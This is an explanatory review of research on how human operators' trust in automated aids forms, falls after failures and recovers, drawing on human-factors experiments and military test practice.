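# How operators' trust in automated aids changes over long use: first failures, complacency and military testing

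## What do trust, reliance and complacency mean, and how are they measured?

Trust in automation is a subject within human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. It concerns people who remain responsible for a task while a machine does part of it, such as pilots with an autopilot, security staff with a scanner that flags suspect bags, or ship's officers with automatic navigation. An automated aid is any system that alerts, diagnoses, recommends or acts for an operator, whether or not it uses machine learning. No aid is always right, so the operator has to keep deciding how far to follow it. The engineer Thomas Sheridan argued from the 1970s that trust might govern how people deal with machines much as it governs how they deal with each other. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed the resulting research and is still a starting point for later work.

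An air-defence operator, for example, watches a screen that shows each object followed by radar as a track. An automated aid labels every track as a friendly aircraft, a hostile aircraft or a missile. The operator can accept the label at once or first check the track's speed, its altitude and whether it answers the coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Looking up such independent information to confirm the aid's output is called verification. Crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system had this kind of job in 2003, when they shot down two friendly aircraft. The aid's reliability is the share of cases in which it is right. If it labels 190 of 200 tracks correctly during one watch, its reliability is 95 per cent.

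### Trust and reliance

Trust is the operator's belief that the aid will do its job, in this case that it will label the next track correctly. Reliance is what the operator does with the label, which may be to accept, check, override or ignore it. Lee and See define trust slightly more precisely, as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. If the operator could see at a glance whether each label was right, or if a wrong label did no harm, the operator would not need to trust the aid.

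Lee and See connect trust with reliance using a four-step model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Experience and hearsay give the operator beliefs about the aid, such as that it handled yesterday's tracks well. Those beliefs shape an attitude, which is trust. Trust shapes an intention, such as to accept the aid's labels tonight, and the intention leads to behaviour, which is reliance, as far as circumstances allow.

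Operators' reliance on an aid can differ from their trust in it. A crew member with forty tracks on the screen may distrust the aid but accept its labels because there is no time to check them. Another may trust the aid but still check every label, because standing orders require it or because they have more confidence in their own reading of the radar. A third may trust it but leave it switched off because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* discusses work by Schmitt and colleagues, who named this mismatch the "trust reliance paradox". It is less of a paradox once workload, time and self-confidence are considered, but it makes reliance an imperfect measure of trust, as *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* also cautions.

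Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, offer a different definition, written for people who test military systems. They define trust as a state, brought about by the trusting party, in which the trusted party holds power over some of the trusting party's goals and the trusting party believes they could not have achieved those goals better alone. Unlike Lee and See's definition, this one compares the aid with the operator's own ability. A crew member who thinks the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, and their own eye 99 per cent, does not trust the aid by this definition, but might still rate it highly on a questionnaire. The definition is also closer to action, because it involves handing over power.

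Because of that closeness, an overloaded operator who leaves the labelling to a mediocre aid, knowing that they cannot keep up unaided, seems to satisfy the wording. Yet elsewhere in the same article, Razin and Alexander distinguish between trusting a system and relying on it because one cannot handle more work. It therefore seems safer to measure both belief and behaviour, and to do so separately.

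Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the aid. Razin and Alexander stress that it depends on the operator's goals, the surroundings and the level of risk, so an aid that is trustworthy over an empty desert may not be trustworthy over a busy civil air corridor. Calibrated trust matches how well the aid performs in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds performance overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. The corresponding failures of behaviour are misuse, which is relying on an aid inappropriately, and disuse, which is rejecting an aid that would have helped. As an example of disuse, they cite some paper mill operators who refused to work with automatic controllers.

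An operator's trust can match an aid's average performance and still be wrong in every particular case. If the aid labels missiles correctly 99 times in 100 but slow, low-flying helicopters only 80 times in 100, an operator who trusts it equally on both shows what Lee and See call low functional specificity. If jamming degrades the aid at noon and the operator's trust does not fall until the evening, temporal specificity is low. If large differences in performance produce only small differences in trust, resolution is low. The highest possible trust is therefore a poor design goal, as Razin and Alexander insist.

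An operator's first failure is the first wrong label that operator sees from the aid, even if the aid has already made the same mistake with other operators. The first-failure effect is the finding, not always replicated, that operators handle this error worse than later ones. When a software update replaces the aid with a new version, operators may transfer their trust or distrust of the old version to the new one, which researchers call trust carryover.

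### Complacency and automation bias

In everyday speech complacency is a character flaw. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, gave the word a working definition with three parts:

1. An operator monitors an automated system.
2. The operator does so less than some standard or optimum requires.
3. The shortfall has a directly observable effect on how the system performs.

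If the crew member's unit requires three checks on every track (speed, altitude and radio reply) and the crew member makes only one, the second part of the definition is met. If the crew member misses a wrong label as a result, the third part is also met.

At twenty seconds a label, verifying all 200 tracks would take more than an hour of the watch, so an operator who skips some may be using attention sensibly. Without a stated standard for how much to check, nobody can say whether the operator checked too little, which is one reason researchers still dispute whether complacency is a sound concept. The third part of the definition also means, oddly, that an operator who checks nothing does not yet count as complacent if the aid makes no mistakes during the watch, because nothing has gone wrong. Razin and Alexander use the word more loosely, for the point at which someone stops monitoring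 an aid or reflecting on its advice, and by that usage the same operator would be complacent.

Complacency differs from the vigilance decrement, which is the decline in detecting rare signals as a watch goes on and can occur without an aid. An aid may change the task by cueing, which means marking where or when a target may appear.

Automation bias is letting the aid's output replace one's own search for and weighing of information. It overlaps with complacency, and a single missed error may involve both, but each can occur without the other. Suppose the crew member opens all three pieces of information, sees that the altitude does not fit a missile, and still accepts the label "missile". This is automation bias without complacency, because the crew member's monitoring met the standard but they then gave the label more weight than the evidence.

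Operators can make two kinds of error when using an aid. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when the aid labels an airliner a missile and the crew fires. An omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no alert, as when the aid doesn't flag a real missile and the crew doesn't respond. Lee and See mention a civilian case that fits an omission error. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Neither term specifies a cause, and overload or poor training can lead to either error even when an operator trusts the aid very little.

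### Measures and their blind spots

In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found thirty ways researchers have measured trust and sorted them into self-report, behaviour and physiology. The first two matter most for long-term use.

Researchers usually measure trust itself with rating scales. The best-known published scale is a checklist of twelve statements, some about trust and some about distrust, which researchers normally hand out after a block of work or at the end. Kohn and colleagues report that home-made scales are even more common, often with a single question about how much the person trusts the system. Some researchers ask about both trust in the aid and confidence in doing the task by hand, since the difference between the answers should predict whether the person uses the aid or does the task themselves. For frequent sampling, operators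 can indicate whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same since they last answered. Razin and Alexander recommend short surveys during a task and longer ones before or after it, and they warn that too many questions tire people and spoil the answers.

A rating captures only what the operator is aware of and willing to report. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* also lists recall bias as a weakness, and *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes ratings as too intrusive for applied settings. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, point out that many questionnaires mix trust as an attitude with trust as an intention to act. Despite its name, the twenty-item Complacency Potential Rating Scale records attitudes to automation in general, usually before the person has used the aid,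 so a high score does not show that anyone skipped a check.

The share of necessary information that an operator checks is the measure closest to the second part of Parasuraman and Manzey's definition. If each of 200 tracks requires three checks, an operator who makes 420 of the 600 checks has verified 70 per cent of the necessary information. This measure works even on a watch in which the aid makes no mistakes, so it is useful for following one person over a long period. It requires either a display that hides each item until the operator opens it or equipment that tracks the eyes. It records whether the operator looked at an item but not whether they understood or used it, so the crew member who read the altitude and disregarded it would get a full score.

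Detection of failures measures what proportion of the aid's errors the operator catches, and how quickly. Of the available measures, it is the closest to what a commander cares about, but a reliable aid makes too few errors to measure it well. At 95 per cent reliability the crew member meets ten wrong labels in a watch, but at 99.5 per cent only one, so the score can only be zero or 100 per cent. Evaluators can add seeded faults, which are errors they deliberately put into the aid's output. A missed error still may not mean that the operator failed to check, because some errors are hard to spot even for someone who checks everything. Comparing the result with how well the same people do the task without the aid helps to separate errors that were hard to spot from errors that operators missed because they didn't check.

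Acceptance and override logs are the easiest measure to collect, since the software can record them without interrupting the operator, but they are also easy to misread. In the watch of 200 tracks, an operator who verifies every label and catches all ten errors accepts 190 labels, or 95 per cent. An operator who never looks accepts all 200. A third operator, who also never looks but overrides ten correct labels on a hunch, accepts 190 as well. The best and worst performers of the three therefore have the same acceptance rate, and they can be distinguished only if the log separates the aid's right answers from its wrong ones. That requires knowing the truth about every track, which may be hard to establish outside a laboratory or a test range. Some aids also act unless the operator objects, so the log has no entry either for an operator who checks and agrees or for one who is looking elsewhere.

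It is hard to tell from even an accurate log of an operator's actions whether the operator trusts an aid. Stites and colleagues observe that two people can make the same decision to rely on an aid when only one of them thinks it trustworthy. Physiological signals such as heart rate or brain activity might help measure trust without interrupting the work, although heart rate may reflect stress or workload as much as trust. Researchers therefore often combine several measures, but these do not always agree, partly because they operate on different timescales. A single measurement also cannot show how trust changes, so longitudinal evaluations repeat the measurement on the same operators over weeks, months or years of use.

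### Developmental and operational tests

A new military aid normally goes through two kinds of test before units receive it. Developmental testing checks the design against its technical specification while engineers can still change it. For the labelling aid, this might mean playing recorded radar tracks into the software and counting the correct labels. Operational testing checks whether representative users can carry out their mission with the system, under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. Contractors and the government both do developmental testing, while the government conducts operational testing, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the traditional sequence in the US Air Force, in which a system that fails developmental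 testing goes back to its designers and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. A system that passes both is cleared for use by ordinary units. Current US policy also encourages the two groups of testers to plan together and share data. Trust and reliance depend on who is using the aid and for what, so operational testing is the natural place to measure them before fielding. The Pentagon office that oversees operational testing lost much of its staff in 2025, and GAO found in 2026 that the cuts had reduced its capacity for oversight.

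## How far does trust fall after a first failure, and how long does it take to return?

Trust usually drops as soon as an aid fails and returns gradually if the aid then works properly. In laboratory experiments, recovery has taken from one further manoeuvre of a simulated car to about two hours of work. Those experiments differed in what went wrong, how operators found out and how often the researchers asked about trust, so no single recovery time applies to all aids. After an early failure, operators may keep checking the aid often even as their trust ratings recover.

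### A simulated milk plant

Much of the early evidence comes from John Lee, who later co-wrote the 2004 review, and his doctoral supervisor, Neville Moray. In the early 1990s they had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could leave each of the plant's three controllers on automatic or take over by hand, and they rated their trust from 1 to 10 from trial to trial.

During some trials the plant developed a fault. *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), which adapted the results for fighter cockpits, describes a fault as the gap between the operator's setting and the controller's output. With a 15 per cent fault, a setting of 100 would produce about 85 or 115. The average fault ranged from 15 to 35 per cent, with random variation added, so the operator saw an unsteady output rather than a constant error. Some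 faults were transient and others continuous. The operators were novices, and experienced staff might react less sharply to one bad trial.

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that both transient and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. Some of the loss remained after a transient fault had gone, so trust depended on more than the plant's current performance. Lee and Moray modelled this inertia with an equation that carries part of each trial's trust over to the next.

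In the last of his four experiments, Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. They could also stop using it. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, report that operators switched to manual control when a fault made automatic control impossible. But when a disturbance made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic control, and they stayed in manual even when this led to a catastrophic failure of the plant. Switching the automation off may itself delay the recovery of trust, because the operator no longer sees it doing the job well.

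By contrast, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) found that failures in this kind of task had relatively small effects on trust, and that a period without errors could restore what was lost. Lee rebuilt a pasteurisation plant from a related 1996 study and tested it with 12 male students and later with a group of engineering students.

### One early failure in a spacecraft simulation

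The pasteurisation studies measured trust and the choice between automatic and manual control. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, also measured how thoroughly people verified an aid's advice and whether they caught its next mistake. In their Experiment 2, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits. When part of the system failed, an alarm came on and the aid proposed a diagnosis. If the participant confirmed it, the aid carried out the repair. If the repair was wrong, the alarm stayed red and the participant had to control the system by hand until a correct repair was complete.

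Participants could verify a diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and graphs, each of which then stayed visible for ten seconds. Checking most diagnoses required two to four of these readings, and the most complex ones also required participants to intervene in the system and watch the result. The software logged every click, so the researchers could calculate what share of the necessary information each participant had looked up. At the same time, participants had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

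*Misuse of automation*, an earlier conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey on the same experiment, describes the training in more detail. Participants spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and had to pass a test the next day. The aid made no mistakes during practice, but the researchers told everyone that it was not perfect and to always cross-check it. All participants therefore knew that the aid could fail, and the experiment tested the effect of having seen it fail.

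The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of 22. Two groups received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the very start of the session and two did not. The aid then gave either 5 correct diagnoses over one 30-minute block or 20 over four blocks. At the end it gave every group a wrong diagnosis, which was the first failure for half the participants and the second for the rest. The researchers told everyone to expect five blocks so that nobody would become more watchful near the end.

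#### Trust ratings

Participants rated their trust in the aid from 1 to 10 before each block and at the end of the session. Manzey and colleagues compared these ratings over time in the two groups that received 20 correct diagnoses. The group without an early failure began with fairly high trust, which rose further over the first three blocks. When the aid made a single error at the end, after 20 correct diagnoses, trust fell sharply to slightly below its starting level.

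In the group with an early failure, trust was still clearly lower after five correct diagnoses, then rose slowly over the next ten. The second failure, at the end of the session, reduced it again, but by less than the first.

Manzey and colleagues conclude that after the one early failure, it took about 20 correct diagnoses, or about two hours of work, for participants' trust to return to its starting level. The figure is rough because the last rating before the second failure came after 15 correct diagnoses. These participants never caught up with the group that had seen no failure, whose trust had been rising in the meantime.

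#### Checking and errors

Participants who had seen the early failure looked up 97.4 per cent of the necessary information when the aid was right, compared with 92.0 per cent in the group that had not. If each diagnosis had required three readings, then over 20 diagnoses the first group would have missed about two of the 60 readings and the second group about five. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it lasted for the whole session. Neither group's checking changed significantly from one block to the next. Both groups took about the same time to reach a diagnosis, so the extra checking added little time.

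Having already experienced a failure made a larger difference to commission errors, which here meant confirming the wrong diagnosis at the end of the session.

| Participants who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

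This is evidence for a first-failure effect, but it rests on only 11 errors. If one more of the 44 people with an early failure had followed the wrong advice, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Error rates on this kind of task also vary a good deal. In two earlier experiments with a similar simulation, 21 per cent and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

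Manzey and colleagues had expected more errors after a longer run of correct diagnoses, but five of 44 people made the error after 20 correct diagnoses, compared with six of 44 after 5. Among those with no earlier failure, fewer people made the error after the longer run, although a difference of three people in groups of 22 could easily be chance. The two errors in the group that had seen a failure two hours earlier could also be chance, so they are not good evidence that the failure's protective effect was wearing off.

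To find out why people had followed the wrong advice, the researchers stopped the simulation immediately after the final decision and asked each participant what the readings had been. Of the 11 who made the error, six had not looked up everything they needed. The other five had opened every necessary reading, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow had been much too low. The fifth person remembered the contradictory readings correctly but could not give a clear reason for following the aid anyway. Of the 77 people who caught the mistake, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

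Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It suggests that an early failure might lead people to read the values more attentively, which the click log cannot capture, as well as to open more of them. More attentive reading could explain why a difference of about five percentage points in checking came with such a large difference in errors, but there were too few errors to confirm this.

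### Why trust came back while the extra checking continued

Manzey and colleagues interpret the results using two feedback loops, an account that describes the pattern well but does not quite explain it. In one loop, correct advice raises trust, so the operator checks less, and then less still if nothing bad happens. In the other, a failure lowers trust and leads the operator to check more. They conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust ratings.

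Their first loop does suggest a reason. It can reduce checking only if the operator skips a check and sees nothing go wrong. Someone who opens nearly every reading after an early failure rarely has that experience, so nothing weakens the habit of checking. But the same person keeps seeing correct diagnoses, and each is a reason to think better of the aid.

After one wrong diagnosis and 15 correct ones, the aid has been right about 94 per cent of the time, which could justify a high rating. The participant still knows from experience that it can be wrong, and checking a diagnosis takes only a few clicks. Checking might well have declined if it had taken more work, or if the other two jobs had been more demanding.

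Part of the contrast comes from comparing the two measures with different baselines. Trust ratings returned to the group's own starting level, whereas checking stayed higher than in the other group. Trust also stayed lower than in the other group until the final failure. The researchers did not measure checking before the early failure, so it is unclear whether checking rose and stayed up or whether the failure prevented a decline that had already begun in the other group. With scores so close to 100 per cent, there was little room for a large change in either direction.

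### Faster recovery in a driving simulator

Trust returned much more quickly in two German driving-simulator experiments from 2019. In the first, 31 participants travelled along a simulated motorway in a car that could steer and overtake by itself. They played a game on a tablet while the car drove, but remained responsible for supervising it. After each overtaking manoeuvre, the researchers paused the simulation and measured trust with a short questionnaire on a seven-point scale.

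Halfway through the drive, the automation malfunctioned for 16 of the participants. The car gave a visible and audible warning, switched on its indicator, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. These participants then drove manually until the automation was available again. Their average trust was 5.69 before the malfunction and 5.06 just after it, a fall of about a tenth of the scale's range. After the next automated overtaking manoeuvre it was 5.74. By the seventh manoeuvre it had reached 5.99, compared with 5.72 in the group that had no malfunction, a difference that was not statistically significant.

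All of these participants had experienced a mild malfunction during practice, so the one on the motorway was not strictly their first. The second experiment, with 47 people, included 11 who had no such practice and were told only that the car would go into a safe mode if something went wrong. Their trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 and was back to 5.55 after one more manoeuvre, so trust also returned quickly after a true first failure. Another 12 people learned beforehand what could cause a malfunction and practised the safe stop. Their trust fell only from 5.75 to 5.67. The researchers tested the change within each group but not the difference between the two groups. The group of 12 also received both an explanation and practice, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

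Twice during the drive in the first experiment, the car reached the limit of what its automation could handle and correctly signalled the driver to take over. The first request lowered trust slightly and only briefly. After the second, near the end of the session, trust was still falling at the last measurement. It fell from 5.99 to 5.80 and then 5.50 in the group that had experienced the malfunction, and declined similarly in the other group. Only one further rating followed the request, so trust had little opportunity to recover. Even so, trust may not recover as quickly from repeated events as it does from one.

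### What "slow" means

After five correct diagnoses, the spacecraft participants still trusted their aid less than before it failed, whereas the drivers' trust recovered after only one uneventful manoeuvre. The kind of failure may account for much of this difference. The car gave a warning and stopped safely, so its drivers learned that a malfunction was obvious and did them no harm. The spacecraft aid presented a wrong diagnosis just as it presented correct ones, and participants had to discover the mistake themselves. After that, they could be sure of a diagnosis only by checking it. None of the experiments varied only the kind of failure, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

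How quickly trust appears to recover also depends on when researchers measure it. The driving researchers measured trust immediately after the malfunction and again one manoeuvre later, probably within a few minutes. In the spacecraft experiment, the first rating after the early failure came at the end of a 30-minute block, so it could not have shown a brief dip, and the loss it did show had already lasted through five correct diagnoses. The milk plant study measured recovery in trials, and its phrase "several trials" is vague enough for researchers to read it in opposite ways. Manzey and colleagues cite the study in support of their own finding of slow recovery, while others summarise it as showing that trust recovered shortly after a fault.

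Trust does not always recover. In an experiment described in *Most people don't trust automation*, trust kept falling over 300 trials even as the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent.

Neither the spacecraft researchers nor the driving researchers asked participants about their trust again on a later day. A night's sleep, a week of leave or a conversation with colleagues could speed up recovery or prevent it. The experiments also don't show whether recovery depends on the number of correct outputs or on the passage of time, because both increased together. The air-defence operator with 200 tracks in a watch would see 20 correct labels in about a tenth of the watch, while a ship's engineer whose aid diagnoses one engine fault a month would need more than a year and a half to see 20 correct diagnoses. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving some groups a set number of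 correct diagnoses over an hour and others the same number over several weeks.

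## What makes the loss of trust larger or smaller, and can it be repaired?

The kind of failure may partly explain why trust returned faster in the driving simulator than in the spacecraft experiment. Other researchers have compared failures more directly, by timing, task difficulty and outcome. Mistakes on easy tasks and mistakes with bad outcomes seem to reduce trust in an aid more. The evidence on timing is harder to interpret. So far, apologies and explanations have either restored only part of the lost trust or worked in studies too small to be conclusive.

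### Early and late failures

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people an AI classifier labelling 14 images. Participants played either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Most saw the classifier make one mistake, always a false alarm about something harmless, on the first image, the last image or a random one in between. Other participants saw no mistake. A separate group of 117 people had already judged which possible mistakes were severe.

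After the last image, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5. The average was nearly the same whether the mistake came first (3.11) or last (3.01). But when the mistake came last, the average was 2.72 if it was severe and 3.35 if it was mild. Freel and colleagues attribute this to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events more weight than earlier ones.

Ordinary recovery of trust over time could produce the same pattern. Participants rated their trust only once, so those who saw a mistake on the first image had since seen 13 correct labels, while those who saw it on the last image had seen none. Even if both mistakes had caused the same initial drop, the early one would have looked less harmful by the end. Freel and colleagues acknowledge that a late mistake leaves less opportunity for repair. Researchers would need to collect a rating straight after each mistake and another after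 an equal number of correct labels to separate the two explanations.

The combined effect of severity and timing was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out the people who had seen no mistake. In the military setting, a severe final mistake lowered trust by a significant 0.85 points compared with no mistake, while the corresponding fall of 0.55 points in the social media setting was not significant. The overall analysis found no significant effect of the setting, either alone or in combination, so this difference does not show that late errors matter only when the stakes are high. Each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people, and the stakes were imaginary.

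Earlier robot experiments also conflict on how the timing of a failure affects trust. Freel and colleagues cite one in which a failure at the end of a task damaged trust more than an earlier one, and another in which severe errors did more damage at the beginning.

### Easy tasks, false alarms and misses

Two target-detection experiments from 2006 tested whether people judge an aid more harshly for failing at something easy. In one, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the other, the researchers also varied whether its errors on easy trials were misses or false alarms. Participants who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on difficult trials, where help would have been most useful.

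It is sensible to judge a human colleague by mistakes on easy cases, since someone who can't do those probably can't do the hard ones. This is less safe with a machine, which may fail on different cases than a person would. An air-defence aid might mislabel an obvious airliner because of a fault in one data feed and still outperform the operator on a screen crowded with tracks. An operator who saw that mistake could easily reject the aid's help when the screen is crowded.

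Misses and false alarms had similar effects in the 2006 study, but this may not hold outside the laboratory. Operators discover a false alarm when they check an alert and find nothing, but they may never learn of a miss unless the missed object turns up in some other way. An aid that makes equal numbers of both errors could therefore become known mainly for its false alarms. An operator may also reasonably become slower to act on alerts after several false alarms, whereas a miss may lead them to watch more closely when the aid gives no alert. A single trust rating would not distinguish between these changes.

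Researchers have paid less attention to the type of error and how errors are spread over time than to the overall error rate. Sanchez, in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, noted that previous work offered little more than suggestions about error types and had almost completely ignored the spread of errors over time. Freel and colleagues left misses out of their experiment, partly because people in their preliminary test had responded differently to misses than to false alarms.

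### The outcome of the error

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, tested whether people lose less trust in an aid when they catch its mistake before it does harm. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then wrote about famous people for four minutes so that they would remember the pictures imperfectly. In each of 40 trials, they chose which of two pictures they remembered, saw which one an aid recommended, and could keep or change their answer. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

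| Participant's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

When participants had been right on their own and the aid advised them wrongly, trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed the advice and by 3.7 if they ignored it, even though the aid had made the same kind of error in both cases. Yang and colleagues interpret the difference as outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out.

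The participants, however, determined the outcome themselves by accepting or rejecting the advice. Those who got a bad outcome had given up a correct answer because of the aid, and they may resent that more than the lost point. The difference is small, at 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. If it does carry over to real work, crews may learn too little from the errors they catch, because a wrong label is just as informative about the aid whether or not anyone acts on it.

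The change in trust also depended on whether the participant's own first answer was right. Correct advice raised trust more when the participant had first been wrong (1.9 points) than when they had been right (1.2). Wrong advice that led to a wrong final answer lowered trust more when the participant had first been right (5.0 points) than when they had been wrong (4.2), although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Like the 2006 finding on easy tasks, it suggests that people mind an aid's error more when they could have done better alone.

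In matched comparisons, wrong advice changed trust about three times as much as right advice. Reichenbach and colleagues had also concluded from the spacecraft experiment that failures affect trust more than successes. Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. Suppose someone tracks the percentage of correct answers, and the aid has been right 30 times out of 40. Another correct answer raises the figure from 75 to 75.6 per cent, while a wrong one lowers it to 73.2, a change three times as large. Errors by a fairly good aid are rarer than its successes, so each one carries more information, and the asymmetry alone does not show that people are judging the aid unfairly.

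### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

One theory holds that people lose more trust in a machine than in another person after an error. They know that humans make mistakes but expect machines to work flawlessly, so a machine's error surprises them more. Researchers call this expectation the perfect automation schema.

Much of the early evidence comes from Dzindolet and colleagues' 2003 paper, *The role of trust in automation reliance*. In three studies, students looked at slides of the terrain around Fort Sill, a US Army base, and decided with an aid's help whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

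The theory predicts high initial trust followed by a steep fall. But to show that errors reduce trust in machines more than trust in people, researchers also need to give some participants the same advice, with the same errors, from a person.

Three experiments published in 2022, with 823 participants in total, tested whether an error reduces trust in a machine more than trust in a human. Participants assessed loan applications, simulated X-rays or containers at a chemical plant, with advice attributed to an AI, a conventional decision-support system or a human expert. For half of them, one recommendation was obviously wrong. The error did not reduce trust in the machines more than trust in the human. In all three experiments, people trusted the human most. On the X-ray task, average trust was 82.6 out of 100 for the human and 65.7 for the AI.

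These experiments described the human adviser as an expert, which earlier studies had not done. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, therefore compared an AI with both an expert and a novice in another online X-ray experiment. The adviser was perfect at first, then made errors, and then was perfect again. Participants trusted the expert most and the novice least. As usual, their trust fell after the errors and then recovered, and they were no less forgiving of the AI than of either human.

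Whether people initially trust a machine more than a person therefore seems to depend on the person's expertise. They trust the machine more than a novice, as the older theory would predict, but less than an expert. Neither the 2022 experiments nor Rieger's supported the claim that people judge machines more harshly than humans after an error. However, the human advisers were only labels on a screen, and some participants may not have believed they were real. A ship's officer who has worked with the same navigator for years might well forgive the navigator's errors more readily than the autopilot's.

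### Apologies, explanations and denials

Most research on repairing trust involves robots, which can address the user after something goes wrong. Researchers usually compare four kinds of message: an apology, an explanation, a denial of responsibility and a promise to do better. The results have long been mixed. In *Having The Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) counted three studies in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they did not.

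Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tested a robot's apology on a mock construction site. Thirty students each worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks for a wall and, in a separate task, counted the bricks left in storage. In each task the robot succeeded once and showed a happy face. It then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants rated their trust after each event.

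In the delivery task, average trust on a 100-point scale was 65.3 before the robot did anything and 76.5 after its success. It fell to 57.0 after the failure and rose to 65.6 after the apology, so participants recovered about 44 per cent of the trust they had lost. In the counting task, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1 and then rose to 61.8, recovering about 38 per cent of the loss.

All 30 people received the apology, so the study cannot show how much trust would have returned without it. Some of the increase may have come from a few minutes passing or from answering the same questions again. The more detailed ratings suggest that the apology did more for participants' view of the robot as friendly and communicative, which recovered strongly after the delivery failure, than for their view of its competence, which only partly recovered. After one failure, 90 per cent would have given the robot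 another similar task, but after a failure in each task only 63 per cent would. Several of the participants most sceptical of robots said that on a noisy site, under time pressure, they would prefer immediate action to an apology.

A larger recovery may not have been better, because the robot had not yet shown that it would succeed next time. If an apology persuades people to trust a machine that is as unreliable as before, their trust may become less well calibrated.

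*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared refusals with and without an explanation. Its 38 participants played a 20-minute firefighting game with a robot teammate, which at one point declined a request for help. Half of the participants received only the message "I'm busy." The others were told that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. Thirty seconds later, the robot returned and worked normally. Trust, rated out of 10, fell by similar amounts in the two groups, from 8.11 to 4.26 without the explanation and from 7.95 to 4.74 with it. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 6.21 without the explanation and 7.89 with it.

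The explanation therefore did not reduce the initial loss of trust, but it seems to have helped afterwards. A 20-item questionnaire completed before and after the game gives less support for this. Scores fell by 6.4 points without the explanation and by 5.8 with it. These falls are too similar to be evidence of a difference, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the larger one was statistically significant. The robot also had a good reason for refusing, so the explanation corrected a misunderstanding, whereas an aid that mislabels an aircraft has made a real error.

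Denying the error has produced some of the most contradictory results. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial caused people more discomfort than an apology or compensation did, and *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises experiments in which it sometimes did worse than no response. But in a model of delivery robots, *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), denial was the best message for preserving trust that was already high, while a long explanation was best for restoring trust. Even where denial preserves trust, misleading operators about an aid's errors makes it harder for them to know when to check it.

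The broadest evidence comes from Esterwood and Robert's 2025 meta-analysis of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Each study compared at least one kind of repair with no repair. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall benefit was so small that Esterwood considers it of no practical importance. Repeated failures make trust harder to repair. In an experiment by the same two researchers, none of the four repair messages could fully restore trust after three failures (World Economic Forum, 2023). *WSM-Aware HRI* cites evidence that trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise.

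### Sufficient trust instead of repair

If messages do so little, full repair may be the wrong goal. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that a team needs only enough trust for the task at hand. They call this "satisficing" trust, from a term for accepting what is good enough instead of seeking the best. For example, a team might let a slow robot map an empty building by itself but take closer control of an unreliable drone flying near civilians.

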